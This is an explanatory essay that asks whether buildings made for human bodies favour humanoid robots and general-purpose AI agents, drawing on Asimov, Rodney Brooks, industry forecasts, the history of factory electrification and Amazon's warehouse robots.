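# Does a world built for human bodies push AI toward general-purpose agents?

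## The argument and the three kinds of generality in it

Most working robots are specialised for one task or a narrow family of tasks, such as welding in a car plant or vacuuming a living room. Since the early 2020s, a growing number of companies have set out to build humanoids, meaning robots with a head or sensor mast, a torso and two arms, on legs or on wheels. Their main reason is that doors, stairs, tools and workstations fit the human body, so a machine with roughly that body could in principle take over one human task after another without anyone rebuilding the site.

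Some people in the field go further and expect such a body to need a general AI model to run it. They also expect that model to act as an agent, an AI system that chooses its own steps toward a goal over an extended period. The alternative is an AI service, which performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources and then stops. If every step of this argument holds, a world built for human bodies, with its staircases and door handles, is a reason to expect general-purpose AI agents.

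Definitions of "humanoid" vary in ways that matter for the argument. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a design framework for robots that share space with people, counts a robot as fully humanoid only if it has two walking legs and dexterous, human-like hands. It sorts the partial cases into fixed upper bodies, wheeled bases with arms, and legged robots without dexterous hands. Only the legged classes can climb stairs. The wider definition still counts a wheeled robot as humanoid, even though climbing stairs is a large part of the reason for giving a robot a human shape.

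### Asimov's farm

The argument appeared long before the machines existed, in Isaac Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, a detective novel that *Galaxy* magazine serialised in 1953. The policeman Elijah Baley asks a roboticist, Dr. Gerrigel, why a robot should have a head and four limbs. Gerrigel answers that the reason is economic. A farmer could buy a tractor, a reaper, a harrow, a milker and a car, each with its own positronic brain (Asimov's name for the hardware that makes a robot intelligent). The farmer could instead keep ordinary machinery and buy one robot to run all of it, at "a fiftieth or a hundredth the expense."

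That explains the single brain but not the human shape, so Baley asks about the shape, and Gerrigel gives two reasons. The first is that the human body is the most successful generalised form in nature, so a designer who wants one machine to do many different things fairly well can do no better than to copy it. The second is that existing technology fits that body. A car's controls suit hands and feet of a certain size on limbs of a certain length, and chairs, tables, knives and forks follow the same measurements. Gerrigel thinks copying the human shape is easier than having "to redesign radically the very philosophy of our tools."

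In the farm example, suppose there are *n* machines that cost *m* each, a brain costs *B*, and a robot's body costs *H*. Putting a brain in every machine costs *n*(*m* + *B*), while buying one robot and *n* ordinary machines costs *nm* + *B* + *H*. The robot is cheaper when (*n* − 1)*B* is larger than *H*, meaning that the brains the farmer avoids buying would have cost more than the robot's body. Gerrigel's figures are generous, since the robot option always costs at least 1/*n* as much as the alternative. Reducing the cost to a fiftieth would take at least fifty machines, and Gerrigel's open-ended list names five.

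The larger weakness is that the whole argument depends on *B*, a brain so expensive per copy that nobody would put one in a milker. A trained AI model is software, so once someone has paid for the training, another copy costs little beyond the computer that runs it. That makes Asimov's reason for having only one brain on the farm much weaker. His reason for the human shape holds up better, and the writer Venkatesh Rao still counts fitting the existing built environment among the better justifications for humanoids. Asimov's robot would also drive the existing tractor rather than replace it or any other specialised machine.

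Anthony Boucher's story "Q.U.R." (1943), which Robotics Through Science Fiction (2019) summarises, had already presented the opposite case. One company makes all the world's robots, all of them androids, and a start-up competes with it by making cheap robots, each shaped for a single use. Boucher and Asimov both argue from cost, but they reach opposite answers because they differ on what is expensive, which is the general-purpose android in Boucher's story and the brain on Asimov's farm.

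### The case that robot makers and forecasters make now

Brett Adcock, chief executive of the Californian humanoid company Figure, presents a stark choice between millions of robot types that each serve a unique task and "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks." The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who quotes him in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, thinks the humanoid plan will remain a fantasy for decades, but he describes its commercial logic fairly. A buyer could automate a job without changing how the job works. Adcock's choice leaves out everything in between, such as a few dozen robot types that each cover a family of tasks.

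A fuller statement is RethinkX's *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026). RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, concedes at the outset that a wheeled cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs do, and that a fixed arm welds car frames better than any human-shaped machine could. It expects humanoids to dominate anyway, for four reasons:

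- A humanoid can use existing floors, staircases, vehicles and control panels as they are. A specialised robot usually needs people to adapt the site to it, which is slow and expensive.
- A humanoid is the easiest robot to teach. Its AI is still immature and needs enormous amounts of data, and people can supply that data through video, through sensor suits, or by steering the robot remotely.
- Re-skilling is instant. People specialise because retraining takes them months or years, whereas a software update can move a robot from a factory to a kitchen overnight.
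- People find a human-shaped helper less unsettling to work beside than a crab-like or many-armed one.

RethinkX limits this forecast to "roughly the next decade" and allows that specialised forms may make sense again for many applications once robots are plentiful and their AI is mature. It adds that a robot in a flat, single-storey warehouse may already be cheaper on wheels.

Some of the four reasons will also last longer than others. RethinkX itself says the teaching advantage applies to the early years. Instant re-skilling should become more valuable as AI improves, but it is a reason to want a versatile body, which need not be humanlike.

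Engineers rely heavily on the teaching advantage, though it has little to do with doors or stairs. Liu and colleagues point out that humanoids can learn from large stores of recorded human activity that are mostly useless to other robots. *Yes, We Do Want Humanoid Robots*, a post on the programming blog Pointers Gone Wild, puts the supply at about 82 years of new YouTube video every day. This seems a better argument for human-like arms and hands than for legs, since the robot mostly has to learn how people handle objects.

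Many of the people who make this case have humanoids or humanoid parts to sell. Figure describes both its product and its mission as a commercially viable humanoid. Fortune (2024) reported that when the company raised $675 million, before it had a commercial product, Adcock spoke of selling "millions of humanoids, billions maybe". By September 2025 investors, including the chip company NVIDIA, had committed more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025).

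NVIDIA supplies the chips, simulation software and AI models that robot makers use but, as Fortune (2026) notes, does not build the robots itself. On its *Humanoid Robots* page, it pitches these products for "general-purpose, human-form-factor robots." When asked how long humanoids would take to match human ability, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered, "This year." TechSpot, which reported the exchange, tied his optimism to NVIDIA's business.

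Sceptics have commercial interests too. Brooks discloses that his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and that venture capitalists have asked why it bothers, since they expect humanoids to take most jobs soon. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents a wider range of manufacturers, is more guarded than Figure or RethinkX. It says that a general-purpose humanoid "could have an advantage", but only to the extent that its surroundings suit the human body.

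### Five premises and who holds them

The full argument, from doorways to agents, needs five premises:

1. Workplaces and homes fit the human body, so a machine for them should have a human shape.
2. Fitting the machine to the surroundings costs less than fitting the surroundings to the machine.
3. Across many tasks, one general machine costs less than many specialised ones.
4. A general body needs a general model to control it.
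5. A general model in such a body will be an agent and not a set of bounded services.

Asimov's roboticist and RethinkX both hold the first three, which concern hardware and money. The *Pointers Gone Wild* post makes the most concrete case for a human shape. It argues that a wheeled robot probably cannot get into a taxi by itself, climb stairs, or reach a cable under a desk, and that the buyer gives up too much if wheels save only 20% of the price (the blogger's assumption). An NVIDIA speaker made a weaker claim at a 2025 engineering conference, summarised in AI Engineer (2025). A human shape makes a *generalist* robot easier to fit into places that people built for themselves, but not every useful robot needs one. The conference venue had a specialised robot barista, which made good espresso but could not cook rice.

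Two sources give figures relevant to the claim that adapting the machine is cheaper than adapting the building, but neither compares the price of a humanoid with the price of the building work it avoids. The head of Foundation, another humanoid maker, told the research firm Sacra that traditional industrial robots such as Amazon's need retrofits that take 12 to 18 months, while a humanoid can quickly slot in beside a human worker. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a humanoid for industrial safety work that needs no changes to the plant. The robot is 0.45 metres wide, fits through 0.6-metre gaps, and uses the existing walkways and stairs to reach raised pipe racks that hold 23% of the critical equipment.

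Hardly anyone in the field disputes that a general body needs a general model, at least if the body is to justify its price. Figure calls AI "the key to general purpose robotics." The *Pointers Gone Wild* post ranks general-purpose AI as the hardest problem, ahead of the body. Foundation's head dates the opportunity to 2022, when the success of transformers (the neural-network design behind language models) made it plausible to learn robot control end to end. On this account, earlier commercial robots succeeded by being "very dumb from an AI perspective" in surroundings arranged perfectly for them.

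The fifth premise, that the general model will be an agent, has the least explicit support. Adcock comes close to supporting it when describing the ultimate test for a humanoid. In The Free Press Journal's account, someone tells the robot to have the laundry done before they get home, and it plans, adapts and works for hours in a house it has never seen. Such a robot would be an agent by any reasonable definition. But Adcock is describing a product goal, and gives no reason why a set of bounded services could not get the laundry done.

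Jim Fan, who leads research on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical or virtual body) at NVIDIA, comes closest to making the whole argument. In a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab*, he says that restaurants, factories, hospitals and their tools suit the human form, and that NVIDIA's GR00T project therefore aims at a general model for humanoids first. The long-term goal is a "foundation agent", a single model that works across many skills, many bodies, and both virtual and physical worlds.

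Fan uses "agent" loosely, though, for anything that takes in perceptions and puts out actions. A controller that closes a gripper around a cup would qualify, but it provides a bounded service. Fan also leaves open whether the general model will be a single model. Planning needs roughly one decision per second and motor control roughly a thousand, so two models that communicate may work better than one.

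No single author seems to defend all five premises. People who argue about stairs and retrofits mostly draw conclusions only about robots. The debate over agents and services has a separate literature, which includes Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, in which general capability comes from many services together.

### Body, model and agency

The steps of the argument seem more closely connected than they are, partly because the word "general" covers three properties, each of which is sometimes found without the others. A general-purpose body is hardware that can physically perform many different tasks. A general robot model is a single trained AI model that controls a robot across many tasks, and sometimes across many kinds of body. Agency is the capacity to choose steps toward a goal over time. It is not strictly a kind of generality, since an agent can pursue a very narrow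 goal.

A humanoid robot may run only one fixed routine. New Atlas warns that a robot that does an impressive backflip may be able to do no other parkour, and that viewers who see a human shape washing dishes or working at a hotel desk tend to assume it has other human abilities too. The robot's hardware may be capable of many tasks even if its software covers only one.

A general model can also drive a simple robot arm. Fan starts with humanoids because the internet holds many videos of human hands and very few of robot grippers. Once the model works, the plan is to specialise it to arms and other simpler machines. Fan expects these "specialized generalists" to beat models that engineers train for a single task from the start, as happened in language processing after GPT-3. NVIDIA's partners already include Franka Robots, which makes arms. According to Fortune, it was among the companies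 NVIDIA promoted in January 2026 for launching machines on its technology.

Under the fourth premise, a general body may need a general model, but the converse is false. A general model can also control specialised hardware, so progress in AI could make cheap specialised hardware more useful.

Finally, agents do not need a body. Fan's team built Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft by having the language model GPT-4 write code. They gave it one high-level instruction, to find as many new items as possible. Voyager proposed its own tasks, corrected its programs when they failed, and saved the working ones in a library for reuse.

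World of Bits, an earlier project at OpenAI in 2016, had a general interface but not a general model. Its software read the pixels on a screen and controlled a keyboard and mouse, which let it do nearly anything a person does on a computer, much as a humanoid body is meant to do for physical work. It managed the tasks that the researchers had designed but did not generalise beyond them. General models arrived six years later. The physical dimensions of human spaces also don't explain why Voyager's designers built an agent.

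Even when a human-shaped robot includes an agent, the agent does not necessarily control everything. In *SafeGuard ASF*, a reasoning system chooses the response to a hazard. For a fire near stored chemicals, it starts hazardous-materials procedures, and for one near electrical equipment, it isolates the power first. In 15% of trials, it came up with alternative actions when the primary ones were unavailable. But it takes 0.72 to 1.23 seconds to reason, compared with less than 50 milliseconds for a rule-based system, so immediate safety actions run in parallel without waiting for it. Figure's control system, Helix, also divides the work. According to Sacra, one chip handles higher-level planning and another handles the real-time control loop, and the robot stops and asks a person when it is uncertain about a task.

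## Does a human environment require a human-shaped machine?

Working in a human building involves several separate physical demands, most of which do not require a human shape. The first premise reduces these demands to a single property of the place, that it fits the human body.

| Demand | Legs? | Human-like hands? | What else would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing through doors and aisles | No | No | Any base that is narrow enough |
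| Reaching high and low shelves | No | No | An arm on a column that moves up and down |
| Climbing stairs and kerbs | Usually | No | Four legs, tracks or a climbing mechanism |
| Moving boxes, pulling handles | No | No | A two-finger gripper, a hook or suction cups |
| Handling small, soft or hidden objects and hand tools | No | Probably | A special tool for each object |
| Pushing and lifting hard | No | No | Strong motors and a stable base |
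| Reading labels and screens | No | No | A camera and software |
| Working buttons, knobs and pedals | No | Rarely | One finger, a small motor or a data connection |

Most of the case for a human shape therefore rests on climbing stairs and handling small or awkward objects. These abilities are independent, since a robot can have very good hands on a wheeled base, or legs and a simple gripper. Tight gaps are a weaker reason for a human shape. The *SafeGuard ASF* robot fits through them because it is narrow, and a wheeled machine of the same width would fit too. It is harder to give a narrow wheeled machine a long reach, because a tall, thin machine tips over easily unless its weight sits low.

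Humanoid makers disagree about how closely to follow human anatomy. Boston Dynamics' Atlas has three fingers and joints that rotate 360 degrees, according to SlashGear's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Just Got A Major Upgrade*. Robert Playter, speaking as the company's chief executive, said designers should not limit themselves to what people can do. *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?*, a post on the blog It Can Think, contrasts Atlas with Figure 03, whose designers clearly set out to imitate a person. If both designs can work in the same factory, a robot there needs roughly human size and reach but little else of the human body.

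The IFR published a position paper on humanoids, *Humanoid Robots – Vision and Reality*, in August 2025. The IFR's infographic defines a humanoid partly by its ability to work in a human environment "without the need to adapt it", so the first premise is part of the definition. But in the IFR's announcement, its president, Takayuki Ito, says he expects humanoids to complement existing robots, not replace them.

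A human-shaped robot can fit a workplace and still be a poor choice for the work, for engineering reasons given in Foundry Trade Journal's summary of the paper. An industrial robot has fewer joints than a humanoid, and they suit one task, so its control is simpler, faster and more reliable. A humanoid's battery typically lasts an hour, but according to the paper it needs to provide four to five hours of work per one-hour charge, or else a twenty-hour runtime.

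### Legs, wheels and step-free buildings

Hospitals already use humanoids without legs. *Do Humanoid Robots Really Need Legs?* (Kelly, 2026) describes Moxi, a wheeled robot that carries lab samples and medicines around a hospital in Santa Monica and uses the elevator. Andrea Thomaz, who runs Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, points out that many hospitals and senior centres already accommodate wheelchairs. She also considers wheels safer, because a wheeled robot can stop without balancing, while a legged one that loses power could fall on somebody.

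Accessibility law extends this well beyond hospitals. In the United States, standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act generally require new buildings that are open to the public to have step-free routes and doors wide enough for a wheelchair. They also require controls that a person can work with one hand, without a tight grip or a twist of the wrist, which also helps robots with crude grippers.

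The same standards do not guarantee wheeled access everywhere. They exempt many small buildings from having a lift, exempt spaces that only maintenance staff enter, and do not cover most private houses. Many older buildings never had a step-free route. Even a compliant building may have only one accessible route to a given area, and a robot might need to get behind the counter or up to the plant room. In industry, a wheeled robot would not reach places like the raised pipe racks in *SafeGuard ASF*.

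Brooks recalls a 2019 film by a car manufacturer and a humanoid company in which a humanoid gets out of a van and carries a parcel up three front steps. In mid-2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet plausibly demonstrated a robot delivering parcels from the vehicle into the house.

A machine does not necessarily need two legs to climb stairs, though. Hughes-Castleberry (2026), in *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs*, describes a four-legged robot that researchers trained to adapt to different ground using two gaits it had already learned. Some robot vacuums can now climb stairs too, although the one in Tom's Guide's *I just watched a robot vacuum actually climb stairs* (2026) took three minutes. Neither machine could carry a basket of laundry to the bedroom and put it away, so they weaken the case for human legs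 more than the case for a tall machine that has arms and can climb.

Where both wheels and legs work, engineers disagree about which is better. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Kelly that "legs are a terrible idea", because they add motors, mechanical failures and a constant need to balance, which uses energy. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged warehouse robot Digit, thinks legs make a robot more reliable. He asks whether you would rather stand on your own feet or on a Segway. But a Segway has to balance on two wheels and Moxi's base doesn't need to, so his comparison leaves out the kind of wheeled robot that hospitals use.

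Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, has more direct experience, since his company built a wheeled humanoid, Eve, before its legged home robot, Neo. He says legged machines have improved so much in performance and energy efficiency that there is now "no reason not to have legs." He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim suggests that the energy penalty of legs is shrinking.

Developers may also no longer have to choose so early. In November 2026 Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas on wheels, spinning 360 degrees in the air and balancing on one wheel. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) notes that this version is a research platform the company will not sell. Still, the engineers trained those movements in simulation, much as they train walking, so their control methods do not seem to depend on feet.

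### Dishwashers, vacuums and driverless cars

Several of the most successful machines in human surroundings look nothing like people. A dishwasher, for example, uses jets of hot water instead of copying the hand movements of someone washing dishes at a sink. But somebody still has to clear the table, load the racks and put the plates away, and those steps need reach and grip. This helps explain why emptying a dishwasher has become a standard demonstration for humanoids.

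People buy tens of millions of robot vacuums and lawn mowers a year, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. A low, disc-shaped robot vacuum gets under a sofa more easily than a humanoid with an upright vacuum would, but a person usually has to pick socks and cables off the floor first.

Self-driving cars challenge the premise, because Asimov's roboticist used the car as an example of a machine whose controls suit human hands and feet. A driverless taxi uses the same roads, signs and traffic lights as people do, but its software operates the steering and brakes directly, so it doesn't need a humanoid driver. The road network suits human eyes more than human limbs, and cameras and software can replace eyes. However, homes and construction sites vary far more than highways do, according to Scientific American.

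Even here, people still do some of the work. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars from the taxi company Waymo sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and the backlog added to the congestion. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also describes gig workers who earn about $20 for small jobs such as shutting a car door that a passenger left open. The remote staff supply judgement rather than physical work, and a powered door would make the door-shutting job unnecessary without any humanoid.

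A machine that does the bulk of a job often needs no human shape, but the leftover tasks often require arms and a decent grip. Cone and McLoughlin (2025), in *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, an article for the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, suggest that devices for discrete tasks might prove more practical than humanoids. That seems right for the bulk of each job, but it leaves open what would handle the leftover tasks, such as picking up socks.

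The best case for legged robots is an older, cluttered house with stairs, whose owners are unlikely to install a lift for a robot. A wheeled robot on each floor could tidy that floor, but something still has to carry laundry between floors, step over toys and squeeze past furniture. A machine doing all this would need to climb, reach and grip, and a humanoid is a reasonable design for it.

Nobody has shown that such a machine works. In 2018, Brooks predicted that it would be at least 2026 before a lab demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any US home, and by the middle of that year none had. He describes the homes in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. He has some authority on this, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of the humanoid maker Boston Dynamics, also has doubts.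 In Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025), he says he is not sure the company even believes in home humanoids "in the foreseeable future." 1X is more confident. In June 2026, it planned to start shipping Neo to homes that year for $20,000.

### Brooks on touch

Brooks's essay of September 2025 starts from a point that humanoid makers accept. If a humanoid is to take over jobs as they stand, it has to use its hands about as well as a person. Brooks then argues that current training will not get it there:

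1. End-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to turn an input directly into the desired output, transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing. Humanoid developers hope to repeat that success with recordings of people using their hands.
2. None of the earlier successes began with truly raw data. Engineers cut speech into short frames and split it into frequency bands. They gave image networks a structure that preserves which pixels are neighbours, and they broke text into tokens, meaning words and pieces of words. Much of this drew on older technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing in a form that people could still understand.
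3. Touch has no such history. Nobody has developed a way to capture it, store it, send it elsewhere and play it back.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 low-threshold pressure receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long.
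5. Video of hands therefore leaves out much of what matters, and recordings of people steering robots remotely add only crude touch data. Figure and Tesla, which rely on video, are collecting the wrong data.

Brooks also suspects that the robots are learning the wrong thing. Developers usually train a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's immediate action. But people often seem to follow a plan for the whole task and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

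The third step is the most original, and the fourth is the easiest to attack. A robot-manipulation researcher who commented on the essay agreed with its conclusion but interpreted the match experiment differently. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet she found a way to manage without it in about twenty seconds. With practice she might have become nearly as quick as before. The researcher's laboratory has built soft robot hands that manipulate objects robustly without sensing, because the material gives way in the right places.

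Another commenter pointed out that language models became fluent without any access to the things that words refer to, which many sceptics had thought impossible. This is a serious objection to any argument that a network lacks the right kind of data. The commenter also gave the obvious reply, that language models had an internet's worth of text and nobody has that much data on dexterity. Brooks's best example is that people can reach into a bag, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the one they want. No amount of video from outside the bag will guide a hand inside it.

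### Why falls get worse with size

The essay's other main argument is that walking humanoids can be dangerous when they fall. Human legs are springy and store energy in their tendons, whereas most humanoids are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to put a lot of energy into their limbs quickly. If the robot falls anyway, its legs are still moving fast and can hit whatever is nearby. Cutting the power then does not help much, because the legs already carry that energy.

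Brooks warns against assuming that a larger humanoid is safe because people may feel safe next to a half-size one. Multiplying every length of a robot by *s* multiplies its volume and mass by *s*³. Brooks reasons that the energy increases by the same factor, so a robot 50% larger would have 1.5³ = 3.375 times the energy, and one twice the size would have 2³ = 8 times.

The multiplication is right, but the exponent is too low for a fall. Force grows by a factor of *s*³ for the same acceleration, but a falling robot releases energy equal to *mgh*, its mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. Mass grows by a factor of *s*³ and height by *s*, so the energy grows by *s*⁴. A robot 50% larger releases about 5 times as much energy and one twice the size releases 16 times as much, so his conclusion holds more strongly than he claims.

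In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks slightly misstates the point by making the danger proportional to the cube of the robot's *weight*. For robots of the same height, the energy of a fall is proportional to weight, so the lightweight humanoids that Brooks says many manufacturers are now introducing would fall with less energy. But a light robot cannot carry much, and it certainly cannot hold up an elderly person getting out of bed.

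He advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. This is a problem for the first premise because many of the places that best suit a human shape have people in them. Legs are useful on a narrow landing in an old house, for example, but a robot that fell there could badly hurt anyone standing nearby.

### The developers' reply and the evidence since

A commenter who was evidently writing for Agility replied to Brooks's safety concerns that factories already separate many industrial robots from workers, so a humanoid in its own work area is not unusual. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave that area in an industrial setting, so the estimate can't be tested until late 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the separate work area is a concession, because a robot that needs one is not using the human environment as it finds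 it. 1X has tried to make its robot, Neo, gentler, and *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, another It Can Think post, describes Neo's soft fabric covering.

Figure says a human-like body makes it easier to teach a robot dexterity, because the robot can learn from everyday video. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake says today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person steers it remotely. Since remote operators usually feel very little of what the robot touches, this suggests that a good enough controller could do a lot without a rich sense of touch.

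The same article, from March 2026, is the best check on Brooks so far, and much of it supports him. Stairs and doorways are the features of buildings that people cite most often when they argue for humanoids. Asked whether Digit or Atlas could handle any set of stairs or any doorway, Hurst said, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics after many years there, did not think the problem was totally solved.

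Kuindersma also agreed that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently. He sees no future for useful, autonomous humanoids that control only the position of their limbs. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised at how far its models could go without other sensing. But she thought even an internet-sized amount of position data would probably not be enough.

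That is good support for Brooks's claim about missing data, but not for everything he concludes from it. Modern electric motors can double as force sensors, because the current they draw closely tracks the force they apply, and several of the researchers in Quanta Magazine hope to combine this with better training. But force is different from touch, and Brooks insists that some of the sensing has to be in the skin. The developers' admissions do not settle whether he is right, and his forecast that robot hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036 cannot be confirmed for another decade.

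Brooks's prediction about shape can already be partly tested. He expects humanoids to swap their legs for wheels and many of their hands for grippers or suction cups, but still be called humanoids. In June 2026 the delivery-robot company Robot.com launched R-noid, a wheeled robot that packs orders and loads boxes. Popa (2026), in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*, calls it a humanoid. The startup Genesis AI also chose wheels that month for its robot Eno, but kept dexterous hands. According to Popa (2026), in *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*, the company presents Eno as a cheaper and more practical alternative to humanoids, so the name may not be used as widely as Brooks expects. 1X, by contrast, has switched from wheels to legs.

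## Changing the surroundings instead of the machine

The second premise is that adapting a machine to its surroundings costs less than adapting the surroundings to the machine. A test of this premise should compare output as well as the prices of the robot and the building work, because a process redesigned around machines may produce more than the old one did and so recover some of the cost of the building work.

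The best-studied example is the switch from steam to electricity in factories. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in 1990, when he used the slow arrival of electricity's benefits to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

### How electric motors changed the factory

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, it turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts carried it between floors through holes in the ceiling that also helped fires spread. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

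Factories probably began using electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners mostly put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. Devine writes that this change affected "only the front end of the system." In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts.

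Owners then began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and later gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that individual motors let engineers arrange machines in the order the work required, so materials moved faster and did not double back. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so new factories could be lighter and have a single storey. A firm could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

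The benefits arrived late. Steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900, and electric motors reached 78% only in 1929. In the data that Devine uses for American manufacturing, output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by 52% in the 1920s. Productivity growth also sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups that David and Wright examined.

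Part of the delay came from the price of electricity, which fell substantially only after about 1914. But David and Wright attribute much of it to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was not profitable. Some older plants still used electric motors to turn their line shafts in the 1960s.

David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s to new layouts and higher wages together. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour scarce, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. This gave employers a separate reason to reorganise work.

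A humanoid at a human workstation resembles the motor in the Taftville basement, because it replaces the source of the work without changing how the work is arranged. The motor was still worth buying, and similar retrofits made sense for many owners for decades, so this history is consistent with RethinkX's ten-year forecast for humanoids. It fits much less well with the idea that automation will end up with a human shape. The new factories also suited wheels better, because a single-storey building has no stairs between departments.

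### AI in one task or in the whole system

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb study the same choice for AI in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021). Their later book, *Power and Prediction*, defines a point solution as an improvement to one procedure that can be made without changing anything around it. A system solution also changes the procedures that depend on the improved one, according to the blog post *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*. Goldfarb told the IET, a British engineering institution, that a firm inserting AI into an existing system can normally expect at most "what you've always done, but a little bit better."

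The 2021 paper has a model that shows when this is true. A retailer makes two decisions, which product to recommend to a customer and which products to stock. A correct recommendation is worth *α* on its own, and stock that matches the recommendation is worth *γ*. If the firm needs both at once, getting both right is worth *β*, which is more than *α* + *γ*. The firm's return is

*R* = *m*(*αC* + *γA*) + (1 − *m*)*βCA*

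Here *C* is 1 if the recommendation is correct and 0 if not, and *A* is 1 if the stock matches the recommendation and 0 if not. *m* measures how modular the firm is. At *m* = 1, each decision adds value independently of the other, and at *m* = 0, neither adds value unless both are right.

Without AI, the person making recommendations always picks the most popular product, which is correct with probability *ρ*. The stock manager knows this and can always match it, so the expected return is *m*(*ρα* + *γ*) + (1 − *m*)*ρβ*.

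Suppose an AI system recommends the right product every time, but nobody tells the stock manager, who keeps stocking for the popular one. The stock then matches the recommendation only with probability *ρ*. The return becomes *m*(*α* + *ργ*) + (1 − *m*)*ρβ*, so the AI has added *m*(1 − *ρ*)(*α* − *γ*). A firm with no modularity (*m* = 0) gains nothing.

If the two people do communicate, both decisions are right every time, and the AI adds (1 − *ρ*)[*mα* + (1 − *m*)*β*]. Since *β* is larger than *α*, the least modular firms now gain the most. With made-up values of *α* = 3, *γ* = 1, *β* = 6 and *ρ* = 0.6, the returns are:

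| | Fully modular firm | Fully interdependent firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| AI, without communication | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, with communication | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The paper's examples come from retail. Amazon's online shop is fairly modular, because a customer may well buy a recommended product that is in stock even if another would have suited them better. Stitch Fix, by contrast, chooses clothes and sends them to its customers. If it chooses badly, customers return the clothes, and the firm gains nothing from having stocked them.

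The model has to be applied carefully to robots, because in it AI causes trouble by making one person's decisions less predictable to another. A humanoid that did exactly what the previous worker did, at the same speed, would not disturb anyone, and humanoid makers are in effect promising this. Such a robot is most useful where the owner can't or won't reorganise the work. But it leaves the rest of the process as it was, so the owner forgoes the larger gain in the bottom row of the table.

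In *Beyond the humanoid hype*, Moulin (2025) asks how a warehouse owner would improve performance further once a humanoid could fetch items faster and more cheaply than a person. Moulin, who heads the specialised warehouse robot company Exotec, thinks the owner would have to redesign the process, and should have started there. Exotec has an obvious interest in that answer, but the largest user of warehouse robots did start by redesigning the process.

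### What Amazon gained by moving the shelves

In 2012 Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva for $775 million. In an ordinary warehouse, workers walk along the aisles to find items, and a humanoid could in principle do the same. Kiva's robots instead drive under a shelving unit, lift it, and carry it to a person at a fixed station, so they don't need legs or hands and don't have to recognise products.

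By changing the shelves and the robots together, Amazon could also make improvements that would have made no sense separately. A later robot, Hercules, is about 20 centimetres tall, compared with about 30 for its predecessor, which leaves more room for stock. It can carry about 567 kilograms and has half as many parts, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese article on Amazon's robots.

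*Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots working alongside over 1.5 million people. Most of the robots move things, and Scott Dresser, a vice president in Amazon's robotics business, said that only a few thousand were arms that grasp products or parcels. After fourteen years, the redesign has removed much of the walking, but people still do most of the grasping. BTW Media notes that a person at a typical station still has to identify each product, pick it up and scan it.

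Amazon is also working on grasping. According to Fortune (2025), its Vulcan arm has a sense of touch and can do much of the work of picking items from shelves and stowing them, two of the most common warehouse jobs. Engineers first wanted a robot to handle the top compartments of Amazon's shelves, which are about 2.4 metres up and which people need a ladder to reach comfortably.

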